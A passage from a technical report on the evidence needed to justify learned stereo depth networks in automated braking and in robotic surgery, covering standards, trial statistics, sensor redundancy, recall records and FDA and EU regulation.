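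The specification also requires extra distance to allow for position error. A tolerance zone surrounds the detection zone, and within it the device may detect a person less reliably than required. If a person walks at 1.6 m/s towards a machine that needs half a second to stop, they cover 0.8 m in that time, so the device must detect them at least that far from the machine. A tolerance zone 0.2 m deep increases this distance to 1.0 m. If the device loses detection capability, it must register the loss and lock the machine out.

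Developers of mobile robots can apply these ideas but not the specification itself, which excludes moving installations, variable baselines and complex classification of objects. Outdoor use, changing backgrounds and horizontally facing cameras may need further tests, and all three apply to a delivery robot. Where the specification lacks a provision, it refers to IEC TS 62998-1, a more general specification for safety sensors. ISO/PAS 8800 does not cover mobile robots either, because it applies only to series-production road vehicles.

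The working group recommended independent expert review. It considered these devices unsuitable for safety uses unless confidence was high, even though they are stationary and usually work in a factory.

### What is binding

None of these documents is law in itself. IEC describes its publications as recommendations for international use, and ISO standards have the same status until a law or contract refers to them. ISO/PAS 8800 is also less settled than a full standard. ISO changed its status to "to be revised" in February 2026, a little over a year after publication.

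Binding vehicle regulations mostly cover how the car behaves. For example, a United Nations regulation on automatic emergency braking, which governments adopted in draft in 2019, sets performance requirements that include braking for pedestrians. A car can pass such tests without anyone examining its depth estimates. The European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI to be robust and overseen by humans, but for cars it leaves most of these duties to future changes in vehicle-approval law.

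### The AMLAS method

Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out how to argue that a learned component is safe enough for a particular system. The method has six stages, and each one produces evidence and a part of the argument. A developer could apply them to the braking car as follows:

1. Define the component's task and its place in the system. The network supplies depth for braking, and other software decides when to brake.
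2. Turn the system's safety requirement into requirements for the network, such as the limit of 0.71 pixels at 50 m and the conditions in which it must hold.
3. Specify and check the data, including the obstacles, distances, weather and light levels it must contain.
4. Train the network and justify the choice of design and settings.
5. Test it on data that the people who trained it have not seen.
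6. Install it in the vehicle and check that it still meets the requirements with the real cameras, processor and time limits.

The argument takes the form of a diagram in which each claim rests on smaller claims and finally on evidence. A claim that the test data represent winter roads might rest on a count of test scenes by temperature and road surface. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a learned component in a pedestrian emergency-braking system. It lists 34 pieces of evidence and links the method to ISO 21448.

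AMLAS organises evidence but does not set a pass mark. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) objects that engineers have to fill in the AMLAS templates by hand, which may not scale to systems with many learned components. It also objects that AMLAS does not fully explain how its arguments fit into the safety case for the whole vehicle. Salay and colleagues' method addresses this second problem, so a developer could use it with AMLAS.

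### Building the safety case

The safety case begins with the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions under which the system is meant to work. In the example, these might be dry roads or light rain, daylight, speeds up to 20 m/s and visibility above 200 m. The vehicle must be able to detect when it leaves these conditions. A restriction such as "no dense fog" is useless if only the stereo network measures the fog. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) cites an ISO standard from 2023 and a British guide from 2025 on how to describe such a domain.

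Depth estimation needs separate requirements for each object and distance, because a pedestrian, a dark van and a fallen branch differ in size, texture and the harm a collision would cause. At 50 m, a branch 10 cm thick is only about 1.4 pixels thick in KITTI's images, so the developer may have to lower the car's speed instead of requiring more accurate depth estimates.

The test routes, cameras and days should differ from those in the training data, so splitting one drive into training and test frames is not enough. The reference depth must also be much more accurate than the error limit. At 50 m, a laser scanner with a 5 cm error is accurate enough, but another stereo network is not.

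**Tests of known failures.** Ordinary driving contains too few difficult cases, so the developer has to create them. The next table lists proposed tests for the failures already described.

| Known failure | Test | What the developer must show |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating patterns | Striped and railed obstacles, with spacings smaller and larger than the baseline | The measured distance stays within the limit |
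| Camera misalignment | Turn one camera by 0.05 degrees and more during a drive | Recalibration corrects it, or the car slows down, before the limit is exceeded |
| Rain, fog and darkness | The same obstacles at graded levels of rain, visibility and light | The limit holds inside the stated domain, and the car detects when it has left it |
| Dirt, scratches or glare on one lens | Treated lens covers, with low sun and headlights | No missed obstacle and few false ones |
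| Glass, mirrors and wet roads | Glass doors for robots, reflective roads for cars | The planner treats doubtful areas as unknown space |
| Deliberate patterns | A new search for patterns against the final network | The vehicle still stops for the obstacle |

**Run-time checks.** A confidence estimate or second sensor reduces risk only through the errors it catches. If the network's error exceeds the limit in one of 10,000 approaches and a check catches 90% of these cases, an uncaught error occurs in one of 100,000 approaches. To show with 95% confidence that the check catches at least 90% of failures, it would have to catch 29 out of 29 independent failures. These failures must be realistic, because a check that catches random noise may miss a shifted stripe.

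The half-second delay includes the camera exposure, the network, the planner and the brakes. FoundationStereo would use almost all of it on a desktop graphics card. Track tests with soft targets show whether the complete vehicle stops in time and whether it brakes too often when it doesn't need to.

After release, manufacturers need to collect near misses and unnecessary braking. They also need to retest the whole network after every update, not only the improved function, since new weights can change the output everywhere. Fine-tuning on indoor glass, for example, made one network useless on roads. Repairs can also undo an update. *改善箇所説明図*, a recall notice from Japan's transport ministry (MLIT), reports that a manufacturer had let old spare parts back into cars. The software in those parts could mistake roadside barriers for an obstacle and brake hard.

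At each step, reviewers should look for reasons a claim might be false. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) calls these defeaters and makes them part of the argument. A defeater for the test data might be that all the night scenes came from one well-lit city.

### How many trials a low failure rate needs

Suppose a system fails with probability *p* in each independent trial. The chance that it passes *n* trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95% confidence that the failure rate is below *p*, this chance must be at most 5%, so

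n ≥ ln 20 / p ≈ 3 / p.

Showing that a system meets a limit of one failure per million trials therefore takes about 3 million trials without a failure. If one failure occurs, the test must run to 4.7 million trials, and if two occur, to 6.3 million. The system also has to be much better than the limit to have a good chance of passing. A system that averages one failure per million trials would pass the 3-million-trial test only 5% of the time, while one that fails a tenth as often would pass 74% of the time.

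A trial here is an approach to an obstacle, not a video frame, because a network that misjudges a dark van in one frame will probably misjudge it in the next. At 20 frames a second, a camera records 3 million frames in 42 hours, but if each approach lasts 5 seconds, those frames contain only 30,000 approaches. In the worst case, each approach counts as a single trial, and the data would support a failure rate below one in 10,000, a limit a hundred times higher than the one calculated by counting frames. Approaches on the same road in the same weather are not fully independent either.

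If the car meets a stopped vehicle once every 100 km, 3 million approaches take 300 million km. A hundred test cars that each drive 500 km a day would need about 16 years, and a strict tester would start again after every change to the network. Track tests and simulation produce relevant approaches much faster, but simulated rain or glass may not affect the network as real rain or glass does.

Testing each condition separately requires less testing. In heavy rain, 3,000 successful approaches are enough to support a limit of one failure in 1,000. The developer can concentrate on the conditions that contribute most to the risk, but needs a reliable estimate of how often each condition occurs.

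### What a second sensor adds

Redundancy can reduce the number of trials needed. If a stereo system and a radar each miss one obstacle in 1,000, both will miss the same obstacle only once in a million, but only if their failures are independent. Supporting each sensor's individual rate takes just 3,000 trials.

Fog shows how quickly this breaks down. Suppose 1% of approaches take place in fog, where each of two sensors misses 5% of obstacles, and each misses 0.05% otherwise. Each sensor's overall rate is still about one in 1,000. But both now miss the same obstacle in

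0.01 × 0.05² + 0.99 × 0.0005² ≈ 0.000025

of approaches, which is 25 times the rate for independent sensors. Almost all of these double failures occur in fog.

Running a second stereo algorithm on the same images adds little protection against fog, dirt, a misaligned camera or a repeating pattern, because these can affect both algorithms. A second camera pair with a different baseline helps with repeating patterns such as stripes, but not with fog. Radar is more useful in fog, though it cannot correct an error in the planner that uses both radar and stereo.

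The rule for combining the sensors also affects safety. If the car brakes only when both detect an obstacle, it will have fewer false alarms but miss more obstacles. In another Japanese recall notice, MLIT's *改善箇所説明図①*, a car's camera and radar could disagree as it passed a row of parked vehicles. The system then shut down, and automatic braking might not work while it restarted. A safety case for redundant sensors therefore has to include tests of what the system does when they disagree.

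### Cameras alone or several kinds of sensor

Car makers disagree about whether combining several types of sensor is worth the added complexity. Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, reports that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other manufacturers combine several types. He adds that neither approach reliably recognises unusual situations.

The case for using only cameras is that people drive mainly by sight, and that signs, lane markings and brake lights are designed to be seen. Cameras are cheap enough to put on every car, which gives the manufacturer more data from rare situations. Using one kind of sensor also avoids conflicts like the one beside the parked cars. Supporters can argue that the money and effort spent on lidar would be better spent on improving the networks.

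The argument against relying on stereo cameras alone is that lidar and radar measure distance directly and do not need daylight or visible texture. They also fail for partly different reasons than cameras do, so the sensors are less likely to fail at the same time. The comparison with people is also incomplete, because a driver recognises when the view is poor and slows down, while a network may output a wrong depth with high confidence.

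The companies' records cannot show whether stereo networks are reliable enough to use alone, because Tesla's cameras are not a matched stereo pair and the vehicles differ in far more than their sensors. A slow robot in a well-lit warehouse can stop within a few metres and tolerates errors of two pixels, so its developer could plausibly gather enough evidence to justify using cameras alone. The developer of a driverless car travelling at 20 m/s at night or in fog would have to show that one type of sensor very rarely fails in the conditions that suit it least. Adding a different type of sensor makes the required reliability easier to demonstrate, provided that tests confirm the two seldom fail together.

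### The record of stereo driver assistance

Subaru's EyeSight has the longest public record of any stereo system that can brake a car. *Effect of Subaru EyeSight on Pedestrian-Related Bodily Injury Liability Claim Frequencies* (Wakeman, Moore and colleagues, 2019) compared insurance claims for Subarus of model years 2013 to 2017 with and without EyeSight. Claims for injury without vehicle damage, which usually involve pedestrians or cyclists, were 35% less frequent with the system. The reduction was 33% for the first generation and 41% for the second, but the difference between generations was not statistically significant.

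EyeSight was an optional extra, and more careful drivers may have been more likely to buy it. The researchers adjusted for age, location and other characteristics but could not rule this out. They also had no direct record of whether a pedestrian was involved.

The benefit depends on the situation. *Subaru's bicyclist detection shows positive results* (2023), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), covers crashes in 16 states. The first two generations of Subaru's EyeSight system reduced crashes with cyclists travelling parallel to the car by 29%. They had no significant effect on crashes with crossing cyclists, which they were not designed to prevent. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* reports that pedestrian braking systems in general reduce crashes by 27% but have a negligible effect on dark roads.

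A newer Subaru, the 2023 Forester, did well in a night test by Spivey (2024). Three cars approached a crossing mannequin at 40 km/h, and the mannequin's clothing and the street lighting varied between trials. According to CarExpert, the Forester stopped in every trial except one, in which it still slowed by more than 80%. This is encouraging, but even 100 successes in a row would be compatible with a failure rate of 3%.

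Recalls reveal other weaknesses. In 2015 Subaru recalled 72,000 cars because automatic braking would not work if the brake-light switch failed (Fortune, 2015). ISO 26262 covers this kind of fault. A later Subaru campaign involved the kind of problem addressed by ISO 21448. According to MLIT's *改善対策届出一覧表* (2021), the software in 24,049 Levorgs could react too sensitively to oncoming cars on bends and to objects beside the road, and brake unnecessarily. There were 145 reports and two accidents, both of which caused only property damage. Subaru had already begun a campaign in April 2021 and had to extend it in November after finding a new cause.

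If each of these cars had travelled 5,000 km by then, there was one report per 830,000 km. At that rate, a prototype fleet that drove 100,000 km before the launch would have had about a one-in-nine chance of meeting the problem, though owners probably did not report every case. The Australian Department of Infrastructure's recall notice for 1,982 Outbacks, *Subaru (Aust) Pty Limited*, warns that the stereo camera may misrecognise roadside objects or miscalculate the direction of an oncoming vehicle.

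The system can also switch itself off. Subaru's *WRX EyeSight® Reprogramming* (2022) covers 1,185 cars whose software could wrongly disable EyeSight for the rest of a drive and turn on a warning light. A driver can carry on without it, but a driverless car would have to find somewhere to stop. In a class action described in *Subaru EyeSight Lawsuit Includes 8 Models*, owners allege that the system brakes when it should not and sometimes fails to brake.

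This record is limited evidence for a newer learned component. It shows that two cameras can supply depth good enough to prevent crashes when a driver remains in charge, but it does not measure how often the depth is wrong, because the driver avoids most of the obstacles that the system misses. A 35% reduction in claims is a real benefit in a car with a driver, but the remaining 65% would be unacceptable if the system were the only protection in a driverless car.

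A good record also doesn't automatically transfer to the next version. Subaru (2022) describes a new stereo camera, with a much wider view and revised recognition software, that it first used in the Levorg launched in 2020. The 2021 campaign involved that model, despite years of good results with earlier cameras. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) lists "proven in use" among the conventional safety arguments that have pitfalls for autonomous systems.

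A manufacturer could gather better evidence by running the new network in its existing cars, without control of the brakes, and recording the network's estimated distance to each stopped vehicle. The manufacturer could then calculate the true distance from the car's movement as it approached. If 24,000 cars each drove 30 km a day and met a stopped vehicle every 100 km, they would record 3 million approaches in about 14 months. The method would miss obstacles that neither the old system nor the driver reacted to, so the manufacturer would still need test drives with an independent sensor.

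## What evidence would justify use in surgery

Using a stereo network to show a surgeon a distance requires less evidence than using the same network to stop an instrument automatically. The network may make the same errors in both uses, but the surgeon has a much better chance of catching them when the distance is displayed.

### One network in two uses

Suppose a surgeon is working close to an artery with the endoscope from the earlier examples. One product uses a depth network to display the distance from the instrument's tip to the artery. Another uses the same network to stop the instrument 2 mm from the artery.

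| | Displayed distance | Automatic stop |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The number is too large, and the surgeon cuts too close | The stop comes too late |
| Worst likely harm | A torn artery and serious bleeding | The same |
| Chance of noticing the error | Good, because the surgeon sees the tissue in three dimensions and decides when to move | Poor, if the surgeon relies on the stop and has a fraction of a second to react |
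| Accuracy needed | Perhaps 2 mm, if the number only tells the surgeon when to slow down | A total error below 2 mm from all sources |
| Response to doubtful depth | Hide the number | Slow the instrument and warn the surgeon |

ISO 14971, the standard for managing the risks of medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. An injury to the artery is equally severe whether the product is a display or an automatic stop, so their risks differ only in probability. Suppose the network overestimates the distance by more than 2 mm in one of 1,000 approaches, and one in ten uncorrected errors injures the artery. If surgeons using the display overlook one error in 20, an injury occurs in one of 200,000 approaches. If surgeons relying on the stop overlook half of the errors, an injury occurs in one of 20,000. To be as safe as the display, the automatic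 stop would need a network that makes such errors a tenth as often.

These rates are guesses, and a manufacturer would have to measure them with surgeons. Mondaq's *A Relaxing 2026?* reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sees a higher risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too readily, when clinicians have too little time to consider other information. The FDA's view concerns decision-support software, but a moving instrument leaves a surgeon even less time.

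An imperfect stop can be worse than none if surgeons rely on it and become less careful. Suppose that without the stop they come too close to the artery in one of 1,000 approaches, and that the stop prevents 90% of these errors. If they work as carefully as before, the rate falls to one in 10,000. But if they trust the stop and come too close in one of 50 approaches, the rate after its corrections is one in 500, twice what it was without the device. Tests of the network alone cannot show how surgeons will respond to the stop.

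An FDA discussion paper from August 2026 similarly grades risk by how far a device acts on its own and how serious the consequences of a wrong output would be. The paper concerns generative AI and is not official guidance (Mondaq, *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices*, 2026), but the same two criteria distinguish the display from the stop.

### Dividing a 2 mm margin

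The automatic stop's 2 mm margin has to cover errors from several sources. The next table shows one way to divide that margin among them for an artery 50 mm from the endoscope, if the software calculates the position of the instrument's tip from the robot's joint sensors.

| Source of error | Share of the margin | What the share allows |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 0.8 mm | A disparity 1.4 pixels too small |
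| Calibration | 0.4 mm | A yaw error of 0.04 degrees |
| Tissue motion | 0.5 mm | Movement towards the instrument at 10 mm per second for 50 milliseconds |
| Robot position | 0.3 mm | An error of 0.3 mm in the calculated position of the tip |

At 80 mm, the same shares would allow a disparity error of only 0.6 pixels and a yaw error of less than 0.02 degrees. The manufacturer therefore has to state a maximum working distance and make the function switch off beyond it.

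The shares add up to 2 mm, which assumes that all four errors reach their limits together and in the same direction. If the errors are random and independent, the usual estimate of their combined size is

√(0.8² + 0.4² + 0.5² + 0.3²) ≈ 1.1 mm.

This is too optimistic, because a calibration error shifts every measurement in the same direction for the whole operation. Adding the calibration error in full gives 0.4 + √(0.8² + 0.5² + 0.3²), or about 1.4 mm. The remaining errors may also be linked, since a breath can move the tissue and shift the glare at the same moment. Simply adding all the errors is therefore safer until tests show that the remaining ones are independent.

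The share allotted to tissue motion also limits computing time. Fast-FoundationStereo takes 49 milliseconds to process a small image pair on a desktop graphics card, which would use almost all of the time allowed.

The instrument's own movement needs extra room. Bonilla and colleagues cite a maximum speed of 8.5 cm per second for expert surgeons' tools. At that speed, an instrument travels more than 4 mm in 50 milliseconds. The controller can allow for this by stopping the instrument earlier or limiting its speed near the artery.

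Matching error may exceed its 0.8 mm limit only rarely. If the errors followed a bell curve centred on zero, keeping overestimates below 0.8 mm in 99.9% of approaches would require a mean absolute error of about 0.2 mm. FoundationStereo's error on SCARED's still images is almost five times that, although part of it may come from the reference data. Published accuracy therefore does not support a 2 mm automatic stop.

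Measuring the tip and the artery in the same depth map would remove some of these errors. A yaw error of 0.05 degrees shifts both by almost half a millimetre, but it changes a 2 mm gap between them by only 0.04 mm. The robot's position error would no longer matter. However, matching errors could occur at both points, and a shiny metal tip is hard to match.

### What the standards require

Under ISO 14971 (third edition, 2019), the manufacturer decides how much risk is acceptable. It must identify hazards, estimate and reduce the risks, and keep collecting information after the product is on sale. The standard gives a safer design priority over a protective device, and a protective device priority over a warning. An instruction not to rely on the displayed distance is a warning, and therefore the weakest of the three.

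IEC 62304, published in 2006 and amended in 2015, covers how developers plan, test, document and maintain medical software. It classifies software by the worst harm a failure could cause, and the strictest class, Class C, is for software whose failure could cause death or serious injury. The classification assumes that the software will fail, so developers can lower the class by adding a safeguard outside the software, such as a mechanical stop, but not by showing a low error rate.

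IEC 80601-2-77 (2019) sets requirements for the basic safety and essential performance of robotically assisted surgical equipment. Essential performance is performance whose loss would create an unacceptable risk. An automatic stop near an artery would probably count, but an optional display might not. None of the three standards gives a maximum depth error, so the manufacturer has to derive one, as in the vehicle example.

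### US guidance and public records

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, but the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images, according to Mondaq's *FDA Updates Two Digital Health Final Guidance Documents*. The exemption would therefore not cover a network that computes depth from endoscope images, even if the product only displayed a number.

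FDA's *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) recommends what manufacturers should submit for devices that contain AI. It is still a draft, marked non-binding and not for implementation. In September 2026, FDA also issued draft guidance on surgical robots. Its subjects include delay, control of instrument position, visualization, software and clinical data (Kelly, 2026, *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots*), and several of these correspond to items in the error budget. FDA made finalizing both drafts a priority for its 2027 fiscal year (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

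Neither draft is likely to settle how to test a robot that acts on its own. FDA's *Evaluating Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous Capabilities* (2026) announces a public workshop on that question for 2 and 3 December 2026. The surgical society SAGES argues that the existing device classes suit products with fixed functions better than those that combine hardware with AI.

Regulatory clearance of a surgical robot is not evidence that its depth estimates are accurate. Many devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, in which the manufacturer shows that a product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. RegDataLab's *510(k) K253986* records such a clearance in March 2026 for Intuitive Surgical, the maker of the da Vinci robot. The entry lists the device as Class II, the middle of three risk classes, and gives the dates of the application and decision. A hospital cannot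 learn from these details whether the product computes depth, whether it uses a learned network to do so, or how it was tested.

A fuller public summary could help. The appendices to FDA's draft guidance on AI-enabled devices include a sample model card, which briefly describes a model and its performance, and a sample public 510(k) summary containing such a card. For stereo depth, a useful card would give the number of patients and hospitals in the test, the endoscope models, the source of the reference depth, and the errors, including the largest, at each working distance.

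### European law

The EU's Medical Device Regulation has been binding since 2021. Software that controls a device takes that device's class, so the automatic stop would be in the same class as the robot. Software that informs treatment decisions is normally in Class IIa. It moves to IIb if a wrong decision could cause serious harm or make surgery necessary, and to III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A display of the distance to an artery could therefore be in Class IIb or III, even though it only informs the surgeon. All three classes require an assessment by an independent body.

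The AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that needs such an independent assessment. Its requirements for high-risk AI include accuracy, robustness, record-keeping and human oversight. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to December 2027, or to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The Medical Device Regulation still applies to surgical AI in the meantime.

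### From the bench to the operating room

A bench test compares the depth estimates with an object of known shape, such as a metal block with machined steps. To check a limit of 0.8 mm, the reference should be accurate to 0.1 mm or better. The testers can move the endoscope through its full range of distances, warm it up, turn one camera slightly, and add measured amounts of smoke, fluid or glare. They need to measure depth along the line of sight as well as lengths across it. Because the block is rigid and the testers choose its surface, good results do not show that the network can match wet, moving tissue.

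**Animals and cadavers.** Dead tissue has a realistic surface and keeps still for a scan, but it does not bleed or pulse. A live animal does both, which makes reference measurements much harder to obtain. In Bonilla and colleagues' live pig experiment, the endoscopes' relative position was uncertain by 0.6 mm, about three-quarters of the 0.8 mm error allowed for matching. Even when they left the endoscopes in place while instruments moved the tissue, that relative position changed by an average of 3.3 mm and 2 degrees. This set-up is useful for comparing methods but could not confirm an accuracy of 0.8 mm.

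A healthy pig also lacks the scars, inflammation and tumours that a surgeon may find in a patient. How much weight animal tests and simulation should carry is still an open question. Industry and patient groups want FDA to address both in its draft guidance on surgical robots, according to RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance*.

Recordings of operations from hospitals and endoscopes that the developers did not use in training show whether the network works on real patients and with other equipment. Niu and colleagues still list generalization across devices and sites as future work. However, the recordings lack measurements of true depth. Sharifian and colleagues ran their networks on liver operations from a French hospital and judged the results by eye, which can reveal a badly distorted organ but not an error of 1 mm.

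Moments when an instrument touches tissue offer a better check, because the true gap is zero and any gap in the depth map is an error. Reviewers could mark hundreds of these moments in recordings without extra equipment. But a recording cannot show how a surgeon would have responded to a displayed distance or an automatic stop.

Clinical testing can begin by running the system during operations with its output hidden, so that a wrong depth cannot affect the patient. A study can then compare operations with and without the system. It would record late and unnecessary stops, how often surgeons override the system, how close they work to blood vessels, and any injuries. Mondaq reports that FDA's discussion paper on generative AI describes a similar range of clinical evidence, from tests on past patient data to prospective studies.

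Even a large study may be unable to show that the automatic stop prevents injuries. If surgeons injure an important vessel in one in 200 operations and the automatic stop halves that rate, a trial would need about 9,400 operations in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most studies will therefore have to rely on near misses, which are more common but only indirectly linked to harm.

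### Why patients count more than frames

As with driving, counting frames overstates the evidence, because an hour of video at 60 frames a second gives 216,000 images of the same patient. Bonilla and colleagues' comparison of surgical datasets shows that many recordings can come from only a few bodies.

| Dataset | Sequences or image pairs | Specimens |
|---|---|---|
| STIR | 572 | 4 |
| iMED | 340 | 14 |
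| StereoMIS | 16 | 6 |
| SERV-CT | 16 | 2 |
| SCARED | 9 | 9 |

iMED has about 170,000 recorded moments from its 14 specimens, and the live pig alone accounts for about 70 sequences. A standard formula estimates how many independent measurements such a sample is worth:

effective sample = N / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ).

Here *N* is the total number of frames, *m* is the number per specimen, and ρ is the correlation between the errors of two frames from the same specimen. If ρ is only 0.1, iMED's 170,000 moments provide about as much information about the mean error as 140 independent ones. Treating every frame as independent would then understate the uncertainty in the mean error by a factor of 35.

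Averaging over frames can also hide a patient for whom the network fails. Suppose nine patients each contribute 1,000 frames with a mean error of 0.5 mm, and a tenth contributes 100 frames with a mean error of 5.5 mm. The average over all frames is 0.55 mm, which looks excellent. Averaging the ten patients' means gives 1.0 mm, and listing the patients separately shows the 5.5 mm error.

The number of patients also limits what a test can show. If the network makes no dangerous error in 14 patients, the true share of patients with such an error could still be as high as 19%, at 95% confidence. Lowering that upper limit to 5% takes 59 patients without a dangerous error, and lowering it to 1% takes 299.

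Patients at one hospital share surgeons, endoscopes and camera settings, so 300 patients from a single hospital are weaker evidence for general use than 20 from each of 15 hospitals. Developers should test the network on data from hospitals that contributed nothing to its training data. If frames from one operation appear in both the training and test data, the network may already have learned that patient's anatomy.

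### When a change makes the evidence out of date

Two endoscopes of similar design can need different calibrations. The camera angles that Sharifian and colleagues report for da Vinci systems imply an average yaw between the two cameras of about 0.01 degrees in the StereoMIS recordings and 0.06 degrees in RIS2017. If staff swapped one endoscope for the other and the software kept the old calibration, tissue 50 mm away would be misplaced by 0.5 mm, which is more than calibration's entire share of the allowed error.

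A new light source changes the images but leaves the geometry the same, so the manufacturer would need to repeat the tests on tissue but not the measurements of the robot's position. A brighter lamp reduces noise in dark areas but can create larger patches of glare, and a lamp of another colour may make the network's features less reliable.

Changes to software outside the network can also cause depth errors. Suppose an update to the video processor delays the right image by one frame, or 17 milliseconds. Tissue 50 mm away and moving sideways at 10 mm per second would then appear up to 1.9 mm too deep. That error would use up almost the entire safety margin, even though the network's weights have not changed.

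In the United States, a manufacturer can have some changes to AI software approved in advance. FDA's final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), concerns plans that describe these future updates. Updates covered by an approved plan need no new application, but other changes may still require one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). A plan for stereo depth might allow retraining on images from more hospitals if error on a fixed test does not rise for any patient group or endoscope. Turning the display into an automatic stop would be a new use that the old evidence would not cover.

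After the system is released, staff could test its calibration before an operation by pointing the endoscope at a small sterile block of known shape. During the operation, the software can detect matching errors whenever an instrument touches tissue, because the estimated gap between them should then be zero. Calibration errors barely change this gap, so the software should also compare the stereo estimate of the instrument tip's depth with the depth calculated from the robot's joint sensors.

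These comparisons are most useful when the manufacturer sorts them by endoscope, light source and software version. If individual comparisons have a standard deviation of 0.8 mm, the average of 40 independent ones has a standard error of about 0.13 mm, which is small enough to reveal a 0.5 mm shift after an endoscope change. More rejected pixels or overridden stops could point to other problems, but these counts may miss errors because the network can assign high confidence to wrong depths.

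Injury reports alone would reveal a rare fault slowly. Surgeons performed more than 3.1 million da Vinci procedures in 2025, according to MedDeviceGuide's *Robotic Surgery Devices*, a commercial guide. If all of them used a depth function that failed dangerously once in 100,000 procedures, there would be about 31 failures a year worldwide. A hospital that performs 500 procedures a year would see one failure every 200 years on average, so only a manufacturer or regulator that collects records from many hospitals could recognize the pattern.
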